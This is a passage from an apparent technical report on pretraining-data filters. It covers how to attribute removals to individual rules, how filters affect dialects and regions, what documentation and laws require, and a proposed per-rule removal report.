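Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy strongly affected which recordings ranked highest. They applied five plausible policies to the same criterion scores and compared the top 50 recordings under each. On average, any two policies shared between 19.7 and 40.9 of their 50, compared with 12.5 for two random selections of 50 from 200. A criterion's effect therefore depends on both the criterion and the policy. For example, the handwritten policy deducts 15 points for each rule that fires, up to a maximum of 30. If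 three rules fire, switching one off leaves the total deduction at 30 points, while the Shapley value assigns each rule a deduction of 10 points.

During the search, MetaCurate treats a criterion as dead if more than 90% of recordings get the same score on it. This is a reasonable test of the criterion's overall effect, but it can miss effects on small groups. A criterion that gives 95% of documents the same score could still determine whether each document in a dialect that makes up the other 5% is kept or removed.

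MetaCurate scores each criterion in a separate model call, so a developer can drop one from the policy without changing the other scores. Six stored scores per document are therefore enough to test every combination of criteria. This doesn't work if one prompt contains all the criteria, because the model may score a criterion differently depending on what else is in the prompt.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the criteria in such prompts for six language models scoring stories and summaries. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended significantly on its place in the list, and the largest shift was 0.80 on a five-point scale. Deleting the first criterion moves all the others up, so it could change their scores even if the model otherwise judged them independently.

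*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared prompts containing a whole rubric with prompts containing one criterion at a time. For the three models tested, the verdict on the same criterion differed in 24.3%, 11.6% and 22.6% of cases. Some of this was noise, since repeating the whole-rubric prompts on a subset changed 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of verdicts. On that subset, changing the prompt altered verdicts more often than repeating it did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The two kinds of prompt were run eight days apart, which may also have affected the verdicts.

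For a shared prompt, "switching off a criterion" can therefore mean two things. The developer can keep the prompt and ignore the criterion's score when combining the results, which measures the effect of that score. Or they can delete the criterion from the prompt and score everything again, which also includes any effect the deletion has on the other scores. The second test needs a control in which the model scores the documents again with the original prompt, because some decisions will change even if the prompt stays the same. If the model returns only an overall verdict, the criterion has no separate score, so the developer can't run the first test or attribute a removal to that score.

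Testing every combination by deletion is also more expensive. Six criteria make 63 non-empty combinations, and each needs its own prompt. Kim and colleagues paid about $0.004 per call to score recordings of coding agents. At that price, running all 63 prompts on 1,000 documents would cost about $250, compared with $24 for six separate scores per document. Web pages are usually shorter than these recordings, so the real costs would probably be lower.

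When a filter was found by search, a developer can measure a criterion's effect either by deleting it from the finished filter or by repeating the search without it. Kim and colleagues started searches from the handwritten filter and from one with a single generic criterion. The best filters from the two starting points agreed almost equally well with a judge model's preferences (0.916 and 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement). A criterion that is very important in one finished filter may therefore be replaceable in another. Deleting it measures its role in that filter, but a new search might find other criteria that remove many of the same documents.

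## Does a rule's effect on the corpus predict its effect on the trained model?

Removal rates, shares and Shapley values describe only the corpus. Testing whether a blocklist makes a model worse at African American English requires training runs. A model may still handle a group's text well after most of that text is removed from the corpus, because it also learns from similar text elsewhere. If the removed pages were spam, the model may also lose nothing useful.

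### Equal tokens or an equal pool

The standard test is an ablation. A developer trains small models on two corpora that differ by one rule, keeps the training setup the same, and compares the models' scores. The two corpora usually differ in size, so the developer must choose what else to hold fixed.

| Design | Held fixed | Allowed to vary | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token counts | Amount of text each model processes | Amount of text left unused | Which corpus is better for a given amount of compute? |
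| Equal pool | Raw pool behind both corpora | Amount of distinct text, and how often the model repeats it | Which corpus is better if training can go on as long as it helps? |

When both models train on the same number of tokens, the comparison barely reflects the downside of discarding text, because neither model runs out of text. A test that starts with equal pools of text includes that downside.

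Whether a rule appears to help or hurt a group could also depend on whether each model trains on a fixed number of documents or on everything left after filtering. In the invented pool of 1,000 documents, adding the length rule to the other two cuts dialect A from 65 documents to 60 but raises its share from 7.43% to 7.69%. If each model trains on 500 of the remaining documents, chosen at random, the length rule raises the average number in dialect A from 37.1 to 38.5. If each model trains on all the remaining documents, the rule lowers the number from 65 to 60.

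### How precise are single-rule tests?

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version of the data, using the same number of tokens for each model. They gave the two models different random samples and starting weights, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. In 2024 they tested 16 candidate filters this way, with about 28 billion tokens per run, and kept three.

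The 16 scores ranged only from 42.03 to 42.93, and the amount of text a filter removed only weakly predicted its score. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2. One filter removed 57% of tokens and another removed 3.7%, but both scored 42.58.

Much of the spread may be chance. One candidate removed documents with an average line length below 56 characters and scored 42.12. Another apparently removed a random half of those documents and scored highest, at 42.93. A third, which apparently did the same with a limit of 40 characters, scored lowest. It's hard to see why removing half of the short-lined documents would help so much more than removing all of them. The evidence is better for the three chosen filters together. They raised the score by about 1%, and a longer run on 350 billion tokens also showed a gain.

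A short training run can make deduplication look nearly useless, because a small random sample of the corpus misses most copies of a document. Penedo and colleagues simulated a 20-trillion-token corpus with 100 copies of every document, and a one-billion-token sample of it had almost no repeats.

Training settings matter as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared the DCLM corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM produced the better small model at one learning rate (the size of each training update), and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for how one update changes the loss, or prediction error, on test text:

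change in loss ≈ −η(g_test · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

Here η is the learning rate, g and g_test are the gradients on the training and test text, and H measures the curvature of the test loss. At a very small η, the first term determines which corpus ranks higher. At ordinary rates, the second term can reverse the order. Across 23 versions of training data, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model trained at very low learning rates agreed closely with those from a tuned billion-parameter model (rank correlation above 0.95), while ordinary rates led to severe disagreements. FineWeb's tests used one fixed learning rate, so some candidates may have scored well because they suited that rate.

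### When several rules change at once

Gowtham and colleagues trained 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens from each of four versions of their pipeline.

| Version | Change from the previous version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| URL+LID | URL and language filters only | 41.76 |
| DocFilter | Adds Gopher rules, character-ratio rules and C4's blocklist | 44.24 |
| LineClean | Adds a custom quality filter and line cleaning | 44.68 |
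| FLUX | Drops the blocklist, adds six line-cleaning rules | 45.45 |

None of these gains can be attributed to a single rule. The last step added six rules and dropped the blocklist, so its 0.77-point gain doesn't show that dropping the blocklist helped. The new rules might have raised the score by 1.5 points while dropping the blocklist lowered it by 0.7. Two more runs, one that only drops the blocklist and one that only adds the new rules, would separate the effects.

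In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested filters on French medical text, alone and in pairs. The filters selected documents by medical subdomain, educational quality, or density of medical terms. The researchers trained encoders, which are models for labelling and classifying text, on 20 billion tokens per version.

| Filters | Score (± standard error) |
|---|---|
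| None | 45.0 ± 15.5 |
| Subdomain | 63.6 ± 13.3 |
| Educational quality | 59.2 ± 10.1 |
| Medical terms | 78.3 ± 6.2 |
| Subdomain and educational quality | 62.6 ± 8.7 |
| Subdomain and medical terms | 77.4 ± 5.8 |
| Educational quality and medical terms | 81.3 ± 4.0 |

Filters interact in their effect on a model much as they do in their effect on a corpus. The educational filter adds 14.1 points alone but only 3.0 on top of the medical-term filter. Its Shapley value in that pair is 8.6 points, and the medical-term filter's is 27.7. The subdomain filter adds 18.6 points alone but nothing on top of the medical-term filter.

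The standard errors are large enough that the 3.0 points could easily be chance. The educational filter alone did better than no filter on these scores, which are rescaled averages over seven tasks, but worse (40.3 against 45.5) on the study's other measure, which counts how often a model outscores the others.

### The best filter depends on scale

Mohri and colleagues used the equal-pool design. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on each of the six corpora, repeating the text many times. The filters ranged from single rules for English, repetition or stop words to the full DCLM pipeline, which kept 2.1% of the tokens.

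The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six when compute was low, but with enough compute it beat all five filtered versions, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. At 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking four of the five. The test text was clean English (C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic dataset), so it didn't favor the unfiltered sample.

Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, presumably because related words still appeared together.

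The larger the pool, the more training it takes before filters stop helping. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text from a standard set of filters after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three passes through a pool of 2 billion, and ten through a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that reaching that point with a 240-trillion-token pool would take around 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. Filtering therefore still makes sense for most developers, but how much a filter helps a model depends on the size of the pool and the amount of training.

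*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared several passes over small, strictly filtered German datasets with one pass over larger, less filtered ones. Repeating the small sets worked better, and the gains continued through seven passes. This may seem to contradict the previous point, but the experiments didn't test repeated passes over the larger sets.

Some developers judge rules without training a model for each one. For *CuraWeb*, its developers checked samples of filtered documents with a model and by hand to estimate how precisely each rule removed bad text, then dropped five common rules and loosened three. The new rules kept 87.3% of documents, up from 32.6% under the old ones. These checks are good for finding rules that remove equations or technical outlines by mistake. But they treat documents that look bad as worthless for training, and Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that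 this is wrong for large models trained for long enough.

### Can the mix of text predict a model's strengths?

The results of the largest early test were discouraging. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, filtering or sources of the data. One filter was a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. It gives academic and biomedical writing low scores, so one might expect models trained on the text it selects to do worse on those subjects and better on books.

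Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 improved results on academic questions by 6.4% and on biomedical questions by 6.1%, but lowered results on questions about books by 2.2%. A stricter setting that kept 46% of the data lowered the books result by 6.7%.

The tests match the text only loosely, which explains part of the surprise. The books category is a single dataset, and the academic and biomedical categories share several sets of school science questions, which a model can answer without reading many research papers.

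Removing a source from the Pile lowered scores on related questions in some cases and raised them in others. Removing biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, as one would expect. Removing academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing the Common Crawl portion lowered them by 5.9%. General web pages apparently covered much of the same material as the academic papers.

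The corpus can also change well before the model's scores do. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) reports that as a filter became gradually stricter, book-like documents began to disappear from the corpus before scores fell on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages from novels.

Wettig and colleagues measured how much of a quality classifier's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They compared models trained on the classifier's selection with models trained on random documents with the same mix. The matched random documents produced part of the gain, but the classifier's own selection did substantially better, even when the researchers matched topics and formats jointly. Much of such a filter's effect on a model would therefore not show up in a table of topic shares.

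### Dialects and regions

The claim that common filters disadvantage particular groups rests almost entirely on corpus evidence. The removal rates for African American English, Deas and colleagues' scores from 16 filters, and the comparisons by topic, region and gender all measure text. None of this work compares models trained with and without a rule.

Longpre and colleagues tested how C4's blocklist affects toxicity by training one model on the version of C4 without the blocklist and another on the same data after applying it. The list removed 21% of the data, cut their measure of toxic output by 25.6%, and made the model slightly worse at recognising toxic text. Filtering with a toxicity classifier instead cut toxic output by nearly as much (23.8%) while removing only 14% of the data. The researchers didn't measure performance on dialects.

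The most direct evidence on African American English comes from FineWeb-Edu, which is FineWeb filtered by one educational classifier. Penedo and colleagues measured the perplexity of models trained on each corpus. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text less well.

| Tweets | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | 2.33 |
| White-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | 1.95 |

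The classifier made the model much worse at predicting both kinds of tweet, with a somewhat larger effect for African American English. On the logarithmic scale that training uses, the increase in perplexity for White-aligned tweets was about four fifths of the increase for African American English, so most of the damage probably comes from losing informal writing in general. Perplexity rose by a factor 1.19 times as large for African American English as for White-aligned tweets, a far smaller change than the thirtyfold drop in the dialect's share of the corpus. The model trained on FineWeb already had a perplexity 2.5 times as high on African American English as on White-aligned tweets.

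Other developers can add this measurement to an ablation without training more models. Soldaini and colleagues included the same collection of tweets and the International Corpus of English when they tested toxicity filtering for Dolma.

The clearest results for regions come from models that match images with text. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on three English datasets of 5 billion image-text pairs each. One was a random sample, and a different quality filter selected each of the other two. The more common filter, based on the CLIP model, gave the best results on Western-centric tests. Both filtered datasets did worse than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects and landmarks from around the world. All three datasets had the same language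 and size, so neither explains the difference.

*No Filter* (2024) tested the language rule instead. Models trained on worldwide data did better on household objects and landmarks than models trained only on English data, but worse on standard Western benchmarks. The same was true when both datasets were quality-filtered. These results are strong evidence for image models, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a text-only model.

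*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tests regional and cultural knowledge in text models. It compares a classifier trained on several languages with one trained only on English and with an existing quality-filtered dataset. All the models were trained on filtered data, so the comparison can show whether one filter is more biased than another, but not how much regional and cultural knowledge models lose from filtering itself.

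No one appears to have published a study that trained models on C4 with and without the blocklist and then measured their performance on African American English. Both versions of the corpus are public. Training two models on each version for 28 billion tokens would take at most a few thousand GPU hours, since Penedo and colleagues' runs averaged about 1,100 GPU hours per model, including some much longer runs.

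A short run might miss the effect, though. If documents labelled as African American English are of average length, a 28-billion-token sample would contain about 32 million tokens from them without the blocklist and 22 million with it. Many of those labels are wrong. Training on the two full corpora would raise the difference from about 10 million tokens to about 100 million.

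## What should dataset documentation report about each rule?

C4 is unusual because it is public both with and without one of its rules. Most developers publish only the finished corpus, or nothing, so outsiders have to rely on documentation to learn what each rule did. Current guidelines and laws often call for developers to describe their rules, but hardly ever to report how much data each one removed or from which groups.

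### What documentation guidelines ask for

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting a web corpus at three levels: its metadata (such as which websites the text came from), the text it includes, and the text its developers excluded. The first two levels can't show what the filters did. For example, they estimated that servers in the US host 51.3% of the pages in the finished C4 corpus, and that servers in India host only 3.4% as many as those in the US. Without the same figures for the uncleaned version, we can't tell whether C4's filters removed many Indian pages or there were few to begin with.

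*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), lists questions for the creators of any dataset, including whether they removed any data, whether they saved the raw version, and how subpopulations are distributed within the dataset. The last question is about the finished dataset, so a developer can answer all three without giving a removal rate.

The Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) recommends that documentation for language datasets list the preprocessing steps in order, with software versions, and explain the choice of each filter. For a dataset built from other datasets, it recommends documenting only the immediate source. A statement for FineWeb-Edu would therefore name FineWeb as its source, and a reader might have to check FineWeb's own documentation to learn about FineWeb's language filter.

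The template in *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) comes closest to having a field for removal figures. It has a field for exclusion criteria, with statistics where relevant, and others for charts that compare the data before and after certain kinds of cleaning. A separate section covers the distribution of attributes such as race, gender and language. But a developer can fill in both parts without showing how the cleaning changed any group's share.

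### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form's section on overall size covers the data after pre-processing and has only three ranges for text. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which includes C4 both before cleaning (1.4 trillion tokens) and after (156 billion). A provider could therefore remove almost nine tenths of its text and still report the same range.

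The form does have a question about selection from large public datasets, including Common Crawl snapshots. A provider that used only part of such a dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Providers must also describe how they removed illegal content, but the section on this excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". The exclusion would cover most quality filters. Providers probably wouldn't have to describe a filter like C4's blocklist there either, since it targets obscene text, most of which is legal.

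The Commission left out these details to protect trade secrets such as "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Yet one stated aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its training data. Providers must describe the regional or demographic characteristics of the overall data only if the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to report, so a provider that never measured them may have nothing to report.

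The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers kept that date when they agreed on amendments to the Act, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A few days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 published summaries and estimated that 20 models still lacked one.

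Regulators can get more detail than the public. Providers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to documenting the information listed in its Model Documentation Form. The underlying legal requirements, in Annex XI of the Act, cover curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, and methods for detecting biases. The code's transparency chapter exempts open-source models that meet certain conditions, unless they pose systemic risk.

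California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. As enacted, the law requires them to state whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.

None of these guidelines or laws requires removal figures for each rule and group:

| Document | What it asks about filtering | Removals by rule? | Removals by group? |
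|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Description of any removals | No | No |
| Data Statements | Filters, reasons, ordered steps, software versions | No | No |
| Data Cards | Exclusion criteria, before-and-after charts | Where relevant | No |
| EU public summary | General approach to selection, removal of illegal content | No | No |
| EU rules on model documentation | Curation methods | No | No |
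| California AB 2013 | Whether developers modified the data, and why | No | No |

### A percentage with the wrong denominator

Even detailed removal figures can mislead if it isn't clear what each percentage is a fraction of. Gowtham and colleagues' removal table for FLUX gives the input as 424.9 billion tokens. It lists the 16.75 million tokens removed by a blocklist of web domains as 0.26% of the total, but they are only 0.004% of that input. The percentages for language detection and the later stages are fractions of the full input.

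The column therefore mixes two denominators. By the table's counts, the character-ratio rules removed 25 times as many tokens as the domain blocklist, yet the column lists a smaller percentage for them (0.10% compared with 0.26%).

The percentages for the URL stages fit a total of about 6.45 billion tokens. The developers may have divided the right counts by the wrong total, or they may have copied both the counts and the percentages from a run on about 1.5% of the data. Copying seems more likely. The removed and surviving tokens in the table add up to 9.4 billion fewer than the input, and scaling the URL rows up to the full input would close about two thirds of that gap. It would also mean the URL filters removed about 0.3% of tokens, closer to the 0.9% of documents that such filters removed in Olmo 3's pipeline.

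Either way, the error barely affects the figure for language detection, but the figure for the URL filters' own removals could be wrong by a factor of more than 60. Readers can't settle the question from the document counts because the table doesn't give the number of input documents.

### A minimum report

A useful report has eight parts, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
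|---|---|
| The raw pool's size and each group's share of it | Blaming a filter because a group was already rare |
| Each rule's exact version, threshold and place in the order | Comparing rules that share a name but work differently |
| Counts in documents and tokens, with the denominator of every percentage | Ranking rules by figures that aren't comparable |
| Flags from every rule, recorded before any removal | Assuming that a rule does little because it ran late |
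| The number of documents with each flag pattern, by group | Missing an overlap that mostly affects a small group |
| Standalone, leave-one-out and Shapley figures, side by side | Using a figure that answers a different question |
| How the developers labelled groups, with error rates | Treating mislabelled documents as genuine |
| A random sample of removed documents | Assuming that a rule removed only what it was meant to |

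The documentation should include a hash of each word list or classifier file to identify its exact version, because someone may later change the file without renaming it. Different editions of C4's blocklist are one possible reason two studies found different removal rates for African American English. If any rules edit text, the documentation should also specify which version of the text each flag describes.

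Error rates should cover documents that the classifier missed as well as those it labelled wrongly. For a rare group, even a tiny miss rate matters. If 0.1% of the other documents in C4 were in African American English, that would be about 365,000 documents, more than the 280,604 that the classifier labelled as African American English.

The Tech Policy Lab advises against using classifiers to infer writers' demographics, such as guessing gender from names, and recommends surveys of the wider population instead. This is reasonable for describing who wrote a dataset, but a survey can't show which documents a rule removed. Dodge and colleagues classified the dialect of the text rather than the identity of its author, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable to determine. A report should also distinguish dialect from identity, since many people write in more than one dialect.

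The sample of removed documents should be random within each rule, and the documentation should state whether it was drawn from everything the rule flagged or only from what no other rule flagged. These two sets can be very different. With 100 documents per rule, an estimate that 30% of the removed documents are sexual has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is small enough to notice that a blocklist is removing a lot of medical text.

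Documentation should also give the reason for any missing figure. Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers wanted to know whether information was unknown or withheld, while developers tended to write "N/A" when they were unsure. "Not measured", "unknown" and "withheld" are all more informative than "N/A".

They also found that developers often copied a finished Data Card for a similar dataset, along with its errors. A program that generates the removal tables directly from the stored flags would prevent such mistakes and could check that the removals and survivors add up to the input. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want developers to reflect on their choices as they write. That is a reason to write the rationale for each rule by hand, but it doesn't apply to copying numbers.

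### The report for the worked example

To fill in this report for the invented pool of 1,000 documents, suppose that the length rule removes only short pages, which average 40 tokens. Pages flagged only by the blocklist average 1,400 tokens, and all other pages average 500.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw pool | 1,000 documents, 458,040 tokens; 100 documents (10%) in dialect A |
| Rules, in order | Blocklist (B): any word on list version 3. Length (L): fewer than 50 words. Stop words (S): fewer than two of eight. No edits |
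| Output | 780 documents, 390,000 tokens; 60 documents (7.69%) in dialect A |
| Flags | Every rule on all 1,000 documents, before removal |
| Documents by flag pattern (dialect A / others) | B 10/18; L 5/90; S 5/36; B and L 10/0; B and S 5/0; L and S 5/36; none 60/720 |
| Group labels | Dialect classifier, version 2. Readers confirmed 32 of the 40 removed dialect A documents and 45 of the 60 kept. They found the dialect in 2 of 200 documents labelled "other" |
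| Removed documents | A random 20 of the documents that each rule flagged |

The figures for each rule follow from the flag patterns and document lengths:

| Rule | Count | Dialect A documents | Other documents | Tokens | Effect on dialect A's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Standalone | 25 | 18 | 42,100 | −2.16 |
| Blocklist | Leave-one-out | 10 | 18 | 39,200 | −0.97 |
| Blocklist | Shapley | 17.5 | 18 | 40,650 | −1.60 |
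| Length | Standalone | 20 | 126 | 5,840 | −0.63 |
| Length | Leave-one-out | 5 | 90 | 3,800 | +0.26 |
| Length | Shapley | 12.5 | 108 | 4,820 | −0.22 |
| Stop words | Standalone | 15 | 72 | 24,640 | −0.69 |
| Stop words | Leave-one-out | 5 | 36 | 20,500 | −0.22 |
| Stop words | Shapley | 10 | 54 | 22,570 | −0.49 |

By Shapley value, the length rule accounts for 55% of the removed documents but only 7% of the removed tokens. The blocklist accounts for 16% of the documents and 60% of the tokens. A report that counted only documents or only tokens would make one of these rules look unimportant.

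We can use the label check to roughly correct the dialect's removal rate. Of the 77 documents that readers confirmed, the filter removed 32, or 42%, which is close to the 40% for all labelled documents. The 2 misses in 200 suggest that about 9 of the 900 other documents are also in the dialect. The true rate would be 37% if the filter kept all nine and 48% if it removed them all. Because the sample of 200 is small, the uncertainty is wider than this range.

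### Participant flow diagrams

Clinical researchers report exclusions in a standard participant flow diagram, which shows how many people they screened, how many they excluded and why, and how many remained. Some health researchers have proposed adding the characteristics of the people excluded at each stage, such as their sex or ethnicity.

The reason for adding these is much the same as for corpora. Gebru and colleagues note that some drugs have been more dangerous or less effective for some groups because trials lacked diversity. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to make trial results available by subpopulation.

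A similar diagram for the worked example would show how many documents remain after each rule and what share of them are in dialect A. The table below gives its contents for two orders of the rules:

| Stage | Order B, L, S: documents | Dialect A's share | Order S, L, B: documents | Dialect A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 1,000 | 10.00% | 1,000 | 10.00% |
| After one rule | 957 | 7.84% | 913 | 9.31% |
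| After two rules | 821 | 7.92% | 808 | 8.66% |
| After all three | 780 | 7.69% | 780 | 7.69% |

A flow diagram is easy to read and shows whether a group's share changed a lot and roughly where. But it reports the rules' effects in sequence, so the length rule seems to raise the dialect's share in one order and lower it in the other. Clinical trial diagrams have the same problem when a patient fails several criteria and the diagram lists only one. A flow diagram is therefore a good summary for the top of a report, but it can't replace the flag patterns.

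### Costs and objections

Storing flags takes little space. A document's flag pattern for up to 32 rules fits in four bytes, so patterns for all 252.6 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool would take about one terabyte. Patterns for the 1.1 billion documents in the uncleaned C4 would take 4.4 gigabytes.

Publishing the removed text takes much more space. The uncleaned C4 is 2.3 terabytes compressed, compared with 305 gigabytes for the finished corpus. But without published flags, outsiders have to recreate the corpus to check a rule. Dodge and colleagues report that just running the scripts for C4 costs thousands of dollars.

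Privacy and legal risk are better reasons not to release removed text. Developers may have removed a page because it contained personal details or illegal material, or because its owner had objected to its use. Publishing it as an example would defeat the purpose of removing it. Developers should leave such pages out of the sample and report only how many there were. They can let researchers read the rest of the sample under a restricted licence, which the Tech Policy Lab recommends for datasets that aren't suitable for open release.

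Counts can also reveal information about individuals if a group is very small. The Tech Policy Lab suggests giving ranges instead of exact numbers in such cases. A developer can calculate the figures for each rule from the full table, then merge the table's smallest cells before publishing it.

The objection about commercial secrecy is partly right, because removal counts can reveal a rule's threshold. If a developer used a public classifier on a public pool, a competitor could do the same and find the threshold that removes the same fraction. Some companies will consider that threshold valuable, since finding it may have taken many training runs. They could report figures for broad kinds of rules, such as "length" or "quality", or give the full report only to a regulator or an outside auditor. The objection is much weaker for the many rules that developers have copied from published pipelines.

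Detailed reports could also help spammers, or people who want to plant text in a training corpus, get past a filter. Pushkarna and colleagues warn that too much transparency can make an AI system vulnerable to them. Totals for each rule are unlikely to help them much. Flags for individual pages are riskier, because anyone who can match the flags to the text could use them to train a copy of the filter. Gowtham and colleagues trained one of FLUX's classifiers on only 200,000 labelled documents, so a million published flags with web addresses could be more than enough. The risk matters most for filters that detect spam or harmful content. A length rule's threshold is usually public already.

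### Cheaper versions

Developers can avoid most of these risks by publishing less about each document:

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flag patterns by group | Calculate document counts for any set of the rules | They can't change the groups or count tokens |
| Random sample with flags, lengths and group labels, but no text or addresses | Also count tokens, estimate sampling error and apply new length limits | They can't check the labels |
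| The same sample with web addresses | Also read many of the pages and check the labels | It exposes some personal data and makes filters easier to copy |
| The removed text | Also run new rules on it | It has the highest legal risk and storage cost |

The random sample without text is probably the best choice for most developers. A million documents would take about nine megabytes, with four bytes for each document's flags, four for its length and one for its group. If the developer includes extra documents from rare groups, each row needs a sampling weight so readers can recover the groups' true shares. The developer would have to check the labels privately and publish the error rates for removed and kept documents separately.

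A developer who stored no flags can still improve an ordinary removal table with almost no extra work. The table should give the number of documents and tokens entering each stage and label its counts as standalone or sequential. If the developer also runs a group classifier on a sample of the documents entering each stage, the table will contain the information needed for a flow diagram.
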